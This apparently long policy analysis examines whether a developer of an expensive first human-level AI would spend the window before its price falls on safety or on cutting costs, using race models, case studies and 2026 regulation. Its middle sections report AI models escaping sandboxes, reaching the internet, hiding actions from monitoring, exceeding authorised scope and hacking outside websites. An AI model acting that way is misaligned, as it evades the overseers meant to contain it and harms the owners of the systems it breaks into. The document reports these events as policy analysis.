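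Safety work brings no comparable return unless someone rewards it. Buyers sometimes do, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are safe as well as capable. A law can also make safety a condition of sale, and a company that fears an accident may pay for precautions. But a company that caused a catastrophe would bear only part of the harm, so it would tend to spend too little on preventing one.

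The developer in the example could easily afford the tests. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on week-long jobs would cost about $86 million, or 1.5% of its $5.6 billion. But once a cheap version could earn $36 billion a year, the company would lose $3 billion for every month that further testing delayed its release. The company might gladly pay for tests that ran alongside the cost-cutting and still resist any that held up the cheaper version.

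### A race in which caution costs the lead

Competition makes delay more expensive still, because a rival may take the market in the meantime. Bostrom worked on a model of this problem 13 years before his paper on pauses. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
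2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*.

The last quantity, *e*, is the teams' *enmity*. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

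The simplest case to solve is the one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *seε*/*μ*. But it already wins one time in *n*, and on those occasions it now runs an extra risk, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

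*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows every team's capability. The table applies their formulas with *μ* = 2, which means the largest possible difference in capability between teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

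| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. In these examples, more information also raises the risk, which is a problem for Ord's argument because he wants developers to show the world what their systems can do. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, weakens this objection. It finds that teams that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they discover they are close.

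The model assumes that teams choose only once, so they can't slow down after a warning or learn more about safety as they go. It also assumes that only the first AI matters, whereas a company that came second in a race to make human-level AI affordable could still sell millions of hours of work. That corresponds to lower enmity, which in the table cuts the risk for two well-informed teams from 42% to 23%.

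### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In newer models, teams decide how to use their resources instead of having their capabilities assigned at random. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

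Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part. For example, suppose a race between three rivals carries a 30% risk of a disaster in which a fourth firm would lose 100. If the fourth firm stays out, its expected payoff is −30. If it joins, the risk rises to 33%, but it gets a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 60 if there is no disaster. Its expected payoff is then about −23, so it joins, though it would be better off if nobody raced.

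In this model, bigger budgets always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few firms, because each firm can afford more of both speed and safety, but more dangerous when there are many. High running costs use up a developer's budget, so the model gives some reason to welcome cheaper computing if only two or three companies are near human-level AI, and to worry about it if many are.

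The economists also find that a firm can gain by committing to a slower, safer course, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. In Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), however, rivals slow down only partly when one laboratory does, so a pledge to slow down achieves little unless it binds every laboratory.

Gan models AI laboratories that divide their computing between customers, research on more capable models and safety research. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories put 50% of their computing into capability research and 5% into safety, and the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule on research, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

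In Gan's model, raising the share of chips that every laboratory uses for safety to 25% without slowing the race lowers the risk only to 53.6%. Gan assumes that half of what people learn about safety needs no dedicated computing and that the other half has diminishing returns to computing, so quadrupling the safety share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. If that is roughly right, extra months are worth more than an extra share of the chips, and a developer that kept its safety budget but rushed to release a cheap version would give up the more valuable resource, time.

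Gan's inputs are illustrative. Many come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would spend 50% on research. The laboratories in his model also gain nothing from serving customers. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how strongly the prospect of sales would push a company to cut its running costs, and it may understate the pressure to do so during the window.

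The outlook is better if firms can watch each other and adjust their pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is large, the leader eventually pauses, and firms that are level wait together for safety knowledge to catch up. If the danger is moderate, the firms may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

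Faster safety progress makes such restraint easier to sustain, so the burst of progress that Bostrom expects once researchers have the real system would help. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. An expensive system that its developer used only internally would create this problem.

Firms may also hold back for selfish reasons. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can cause firms to release AI too early but can also lead them to wait and learn from a rival's experience. A second company with an expensive human-level system might wait to see which uses went wrong for the first.

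### When the safety tax is highest

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about AI strategy, uses the term *safety tax* for the resources a technology needs for safety, relative to those used for its capability. In Gan's example, laboratories use 5% of their computing for safety and 50% for capability, a ratio of 10%. Whether 10% is enough depends on how hard the safety problem is at that level of capability.

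Cotton-Barratt explains in *Safety tax functions* that some problems stay solved. For example, once engineers know how error-correcting codes work, they can use them on any noisy signal. Other problems, such as computer security, keep growing as the technology changes. Most are in between and need a period of expensive research, followed by a smaller permanent expense. For these, the safety tax, meaning the investment that safety requires, rises to a peak and then falls.

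He expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, the hardest safety work would come after the first human-level system, when the window might have closed. A developer could spend enough to keep that system safe and still be badly prepared for its successor. The most useful research during the window might be on problems the current product doesn't have yet, and a company trying to sell that product would have the least reason to pay for it.

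Some safety measures also make every hour of work more expensive. If a second copy checks everything the first one does, a $720 system becomes a $1,440 one, and a company that left out the check could charge half as much for the same work. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?*, a forum post from June 2026, proposes keeping expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If safe handling made those tasks ten times as expensive, the average cost would rise by only about 9%. The proposal is attractive for an expensive system, but it depends on recognising the dangerous tasks beforehand, which is hardest with a new kind of system.

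A sensible company with a comfortable lead might willingly give up some speed for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which cares about safety but fears being overtaken. The faster it can progress, the less it gains from extra speed, so it spends more on safety. The effect is weaker in practice, according to the post, because advances spread to competitors. Other companies act mainly to satisfy regulators, staff or the public, and they take whatever precautions those groups ask for, which may not be the ones that reduce the risk most.

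### Two promises that did not last

One earlier promise gives some evidence of how developers behave when safety competes with other work. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on the alignment of superintelligent AI and pledged it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20%.

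Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share of its computing set aside for safety would have shrunk, because the promise covered only the chips it had in 2023. If a company's computing doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 20% of what it starts with is only 1.25% of what it has two years later. A developer that made a similar promise about its first human-level system would need to state it as a share of whatever computing it has at the time. Otherwise, as the developer spent its earnings from the system on more computing, the promised amount would soon become a trivial share of the total.

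Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to reports by Semafor and Transformer that month, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Bostrom put current leads at a few months at most. The change follows the logic of the race models, since a company that stops alone may just give a rival the lead.

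One contributor to *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a LessWrong discussion, suggested instead that the company made the change because it no longer believed it could devise tests that would prove a leading model safe. This is an outsider's guess. If it is right, an expensive system would make the problem worse, because each test would cost more and the company could run fewer of them.

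*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had worked with the company on earlier models. The refusal shows that a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily. It doesn't show a general retreat from outside testing, because Anthropic gave METR much wider access a month later.

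### Pauses after accidents

Developers also stopped valuable work several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Time, 2026). The same month, Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

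OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

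After OpenAI's own work, it was still unclear whether its systems were secure. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found several other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it had since repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

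Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI was also shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI had a finished product to sell and its competitors were selling theirs.

These decisions are evidence against the view that developers would use all of the time to cut costs. But the training pauses followed visible failures, and OpenAI's lasted only as long as the repairs took. The September pause took 11 days, about a tenth of the 3.6 months that Bostrom's model gives for a system with a 5% risk of catastrophe. If a few thousand copies of an expensive system worked smoothly, its developer would have no such reason to stop.

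Amodei called for a slowdown that would not depend on accidents. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. His plan had three parts:

- Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies.
- The companies would coordinate how fast they advanced.
- Governments would cooperate internationally.

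Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect existing companies and their profits.

Anthropic made a unilateral commitment only to the first part, which does not slow a company down. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The release was consistent with the proposal, which asked for coordination rather than for one company to stop, but it also illustrates Gan's point that a single laboratory has little to gain from slowing down alone. Support from several chief executives makes an agreement more likely, but it gives none of them a reason to keep the agreement when a rival appears to be cheating. Embedded evaluators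 could help by letting competitors learn that a secret advance was under way.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a rehearsal

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest example so far of a delay between a powerful model's arrival and its wide use. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial guide. Under *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

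Anthropic's public reason for the restriction was danger, but it was also concerned about cost. In March, Fortune (2026) found a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally exposed. The draft stressed the risk of cyberattacks and also described the model as expensive to run. *Claude Mythos*, on the personal blog solomonneas.dev, quotes the draft as saying that Anthropic needed to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". When Fortune asked about the draft, Anthropic said only that it was being deliberate because of the model's capabilities.

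Mythos Preview's price was high for an AI model but probably not compared with the cost of skilled labor. If it used as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, between 100,000 and a million for work that takes a person an hour, that work would have cost between $12.50 and $125, even if every token were charged at the output rate. An engineer costs about $120 an hour. The restriction therefore looked more like a shortage or a deliberate delay than a period in which AI cost too much to replace people.

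Anthropic used the time both to work on safety and to cut costs. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of *zero-days*, security flaws unknown to the software's makers, and the partners used it to look for more in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic also built the safeguards that pass some questions to a weaker model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

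| Model | When available | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations | $25 and $125 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | The public | $10 and $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Vetted partners | $10 and $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Later in 2026 | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists | $8 and $40 |

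Nine weeks passed between the first announcement and general sale, and the price of output tokens fell by 60% in that time. If cost had been the only limit on the system, that drop would have opened a much larger market. The work on safeguards and the work on efficiency finished together, so Anthropic had a cheaper product ready as soon as it judged the safeguards good enough. Outsiders can't tell from the prices how the company divided its engineers between the two.

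With the safeguards in place, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran entirely on the model's own answers, according to early data reported in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards might also block some harmless requests at first. A company can keep a safety measure under competition if it affects so few sessions, but such a measure is easier to build for a known danger such as hacking than for a system that might deceive its developer.

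Access to the unrestricted version widened more slowly. In June, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company was working on a programme for vetted users of Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline. Anthropic later opened verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, and extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. So a company can keep limiting the most dangerous uses after the price falls, although this protects only against customers who misuse the model.

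The case is moderately encouraging about what a developer would do with the time, but much less so about how long it would last. Nine weeks was enough for defenders to start repairing software, but OpenAI needed that long just to negotiate its outside assessments, which would have left no time to carry them out.

### Whether cutting costs also helps safety

A developer could answer that cutting running costs also helps safety research, because it makes every test cheaper. A tenfold fall in running costs would cut the $86 million test to $8.6 million. Researchers could then look for rarer failures or have a second copy of the AI check the first.

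Jensen and colleagues examined a related question, whether cheaper computing makes a race safer. In their model, each company buys computing and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

safety = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing spent on performance and on safety, and *A* and *B* are constants. *α* and *β* measure how quickly extra computing improves safety and performance, respectively, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is expressed as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

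If the companies are alike, cheaper computing makes them less safe whenever *θ* is greater than *α* ÷ *β*. For example, if *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. Suppose a company starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, and when computing gets cheaper, it doubles the amount it uses for both safety and performance. If *θ* is 0.5, its chance rises to about 91.5%. If *θ* is 1.5, the chance falls to about 88%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

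Nobody has measured *θ* for a human-level system. Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to keep rising beyond human level, which suggests that *θ* could be high. A large price advantage could still help, since Jensen and colleagues find that a company with much cheaper computing than its rivals can win comfortably and spend heavily on safety. A small advantage can have the opposite effect by bringing competitors closer together.

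A system also needs more testing as it becomes cheaper to run, because developers can run more copies of it. In the earlier example of a developer with 70,000 copies, a tenfold fall in cost and a tripling of its chips let it run 2.1 million copies a year later. If each copy did one week-long job at a time and failed dangerously once in 1,000 jobs, there would be 70 failures a week at first and 2,100 a week after a year. To keep failures at 70 a week, the developer would have to reduce the failure rate to 1 in 30,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 90,000 runs without a dangerous failure, at a cost of $259 million. That is three times what it would have cost to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year earlier, even though each run would cost a tenth as much.

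Some ways of cutting costs would also help safety research. Better serving software makes tests cheaper and leaves earlier results valid, whereas researchers would have to repeat their tests on a distilled successor. A developer that cared about safety could improve the software first and let evaluators use the cheaper system before it opened sales. The $8.6 million cost of the tests would hardly affect that decision, since each month's delay could cost $3 billion.

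## What governments could do before the price falls

A developer that would lose $3 billion for every month of delay is unlikely to hold back a cheap version for long unless it is forced to. A government could, for example, require the company to finish its 3,000 week-long test runs before release, but the government would have to act while the system was still expensive. On the estimates given earlier, it might have about six months if the system starts at ten times the human wage and its price falls very fast, or three years if the system starts at a thousand times the wage and its price falls tenfold a year.

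### How long laws take

The table shows how long the European Union and two American states took to turn a proposal into rules that companies had to follow. "High-risk" is the EU's term for AI uses that could seriously harm people's safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants.

| Law | Proposed | Signed or entered into force | Rules apply | Months from proposal to rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
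| EU AI Act, enforcement against general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, first high-risk duties | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act, remaining high-risk duties | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2028 | 87 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

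The European Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, which became more urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Although Europe already had a bill in progress when the technology caught the public's attention, the Commission could not enforce the new rules until 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

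Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Those eight months are shorter than most of the possible periods between the first human-level AI and the fall in its price. But postponing a duty is easier than creating one, and everyone involved knew that the duties would start as planned if they missed the deadline.

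California was the quickest. SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, took effect a year after it was introduced. But Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed. Counted from that bill, the process took 23 months.

New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). More than half of its 22 months fall between the governor's signature and that date. A legislature in a hurry could cut most of that wait, bringing the total down to nine or ten months. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires safety audits and took at most 22 months. The legislature that passed it first met in January 2025, and *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis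 by the law firm Crowell & Moring, listed the audits among existing state requirements in late October 2026.

Congress still had only bills, and the most relevant was the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in June 2026, and it would require incident reports, independent audits and regular safety assessments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

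Governments move much faster when they already have the legal power they need. On 29 October 2026, a scandal broke over the relationship between the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Eighteen days later, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Officials may have been working on the rule before the scandal, but they didn't need a vote in Congress to issue it. Rules on chips would also directly affect an expensive human-level system, because the number of copies its owner can run depends on how many chips the owner can get.

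If lawmakers start writing a law only when the system arrives, it will probably come too late, but officials could use a power already in law within weeks. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would create such a power by letting the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

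### What the faster agreements had produced by December

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took much less time than any of these laws, because nobody had to vote on it. President Trump signed the one-page document with executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 29 September 2026. (His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The companies agreed to four layers of control:

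1. They monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor checks it independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both.

By early December the accord had a schedule. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies would set up internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for their controls and would "aim" to have the board committees meet. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported that they also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

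If the companies keep to these dates, they will have minimum standards four months after signing, which would fit inside even a short window. The order of the deadlines is odd, though, because the auditors could start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

A bigger weakness is that companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". A moral commitment may be enough to get developers to have safety teams, as many already do. It would probably not be enough to make them hold back a product worth billions of dollars a month, and the accord doesn't ask them to.

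Companies that agreed to delay a cheap version would also face antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Congress could exempt such agreements from competition law, but the exemption would face the same delays as any other bill.

At a summit in Washington four days before the accord, Trump and Xi Jinping reached the first US-China agreement on AI incidents. They agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The channel might help if, for example, runaway American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure and Washington had to convince Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said the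 channel's value would depend on how the text defined an incident and who staffed each end.

Eight weeks later, another summit in Shenzhen produced little more. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced that they would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

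A government that wanted to delay the cheap version would face the objection that China would catch up, and these talks don't resolve it. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This more modest step is the part most likely to be useful while human-level AI is still expensive, because those methods would be needed for a human-level system too.

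### Why limits on training compute can miss the system

Existing laws mostly decide which models to regulate by how much computation developers used to train them. The EU's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. The model in Ord's example, trained with 10²⁴ operations, is below both, even though using 10,000 times as much inference might make it perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Even at the low end of his range for how much inference improves performance, it would perform like a model above the EU's threshold, though not California's.

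However, this loophole may matter less for the first human-level system, which will probably come from one of the richest developers, whose models are over the thresholds anyway. According to Ord, xAI used about 10²⁶ operations on Grok 4 in 2025 after pre-training had finished. He also expects the most capable models to keep relying on large amounts of training compute. The models that fall below the thresholds are more likely to be smaller ones from other companies, or open-weight models that a buyer runs at great length on a few important tasks.

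Even when a threshold covers the right model, a regulator can't use it to determine when the model has reached human level. All the leading models exceed the threshold, and one of them could become much more capable months after its safety assessment if its developer finds a better way to use long reasoning. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly addresses this by requiring developers to take inference into account when they assess risk.

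The simplest of several alternatives Ord discusses is to keep the 10²⁶ threshold but add a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models that have had extra training to help them reason at length. He worries that this would make a clear rule less clear. It would also cover many models, since developers now train most models to reason.

Governments could also regulate models by what they can do, as measured in tests with large inference budgets. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model on this basis, but California would need to change its law. Capability tests suit an expensive system because showing that it can do something takes only a few runs. However, a regulator would need access to the system and hard enough tasks to test it on.

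Lawmakers could instead regulate large developers, whatever model they use. California already reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An expensive system makes this easier, because only a rich organisation could afford to run many copies. But a new company might have billions from investors and no revenue, so a threshold based on spending would work better.

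Regulators could also count the computing that a developer uses for inference, but the total would not show how much each task used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's inference chips performed about 10²⁵ operations a day in 2025. The total would be the same whether they ran seven million of Epoch's digital workers or 700 copies of a system that needed 10,000 times as many tokens. Measuring computing per task would distinguish the two cases, although a company could stay under a per-task limit by dividing a long job into many short ones.

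Company size seems the best way to decide who must report to the government, since it is easy to check and hard to evade. Governments could then use capability tests to decide when stricter rules apply.

### Whether anyone outside would know

All of this assumes that regulators know the system exists. A developer might use an expensive system only for its own research, and many rules apply only when a company releases a model. Ord points out that the EU's threshold counts inference used during training, but a company faces oversight only when it puts the model on the European market.

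American federal policy has the same gap. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines the most capable models before their public release. A company that never released its system would have no reason to submit it. The scheme is also hard for the public to judge, because the government had not published its rules when *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) came out in August.

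California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so state officials might learn about the first human-level system while the public and other governments did not.

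The law also covers catastrophic risks rather than a system's abilities. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, for example. A company could report that its new system was unlikely to cause such harm without mentioning that it could do most lawyers' jobs for $720 an hour. If the window lasted seven months and companies reported every three months, more than 40% of it could pass before officials heard anything.

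Some of the federal proposals go further. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would apply to internal use, and Trahan's rewritten version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A company would likely use an expensive human-level system for this work, so the requirement could reveal the system early, but not if the company used its copies for drug research instead.

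Ord thinks companies should have to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term. For an expensive system, officials would also need to know the hourly cost and the number of copies running. With a year of cost figures, they could estimate when the system would become cheaper than people. For example, if the price fell from $8,000 an hour to $1,000 in one year and kept falling at that rate, employers could save money by using the system instead of engineers after about another year.

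### Whether a demonstration would move leaders

Ord hopes that leaders who see an expensive human-level system at work will act before it spreads. The AI incidents of summer 2026 are a partial test of that idea. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that AI agents had broken into its systems, and OpenAI found that the agents were its own. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked other websites, including an Australian government data portal.

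American officials responded to the Hugging Face disclosure, and the White House reached its accord with the companies within eleven weeks. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, which has until 1 February 2027 to report. The Justice Department set up its own task force. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency existed. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed letting people sue developers whose agents hack them.

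Some of this would have happened anyway. Baker Botts says the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies followed the incidents, but Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, a month before the attack.

The administration also openly refused to slow AI down. On the day he signed the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. At the same event, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The Justice Department's task force has instructions to support innovation "without burdensome regulation" (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

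By 20 November Trump sounded less sure. "Problem is, it may be too super," he told reporters when he announced the guardrails with China, though he also promised to keep building data centres. KJZZ called the guardrails a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. The summer's incidents may have contributed, but he had other reasons. A series of technology outages had led him to replace his cyber director, and his party had just lost both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor", though many of them were worried about electricity and noise and may have had no view about human-level AI.

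The incidents seem to have moved leaders towards monitoring AI more closely, especially for hacking, which they had just seen it do. Governments did not impose a pause, although the developers paused some of their training. A demonstration of an expensive human-level system might have less effect, because a minister who watches it write a good legal opinion sees no one harmed and nothing damaged. It might also have more effect, since it would threaten the jobs of people who had paid no attention to an attack on a software company.

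If the FRONTIER Act were already in force, a demonstration would have to convince only the Commerce Secretary, rather than a majority in both houses of Congress and the president. But the emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk. A few thousand well-behaved copies of the AI at $720 an hour would probably not meet that standard, even if a $72-an-hour version were less than a year away.

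## What a costly first system implies for takeoff speed

A few thousand copies at $720 an hour would hardly change the economy. Governments and safety researchers would need to know how fast AI would advance from there. People in the field call this *takeoff speed* and measure it in several ways. A high initial cost would affect some of these measures much more than others.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "takeoff" for the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. In work that Open Philanthropy published in 2023, Davidson mainly measures an earlier period, from when AI could readily automate 20% of the mental work in the economy to when it could readily automate all of it. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and take less than a year to set up.

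Davidson distinguishes AI that can *perform* all mental tasks from AI that can *automate* them. Performing them takes only one copy, while automating them takes enough copies to replace everyone who does the work. The two happen almost together if the first system is cheap, but if it is expensive, years could pass between them, leaving time for safety research and regulation.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) also distinguishes what AI can do from its actual effect on the world. To measure that effect, he uses a test from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Davidson also uses the time economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year.

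| Measure of takeoff | Likely effect of an expensive first system |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI to superintelligence | Longer, if there are too few copies to speed up research much |
| Able to automate 20% of mental work to able to automate all of it | Longer, because full automation needs enough copies |
| World growth of 5% a year to 20% | Small, because the system spreads widely only after its price falls |

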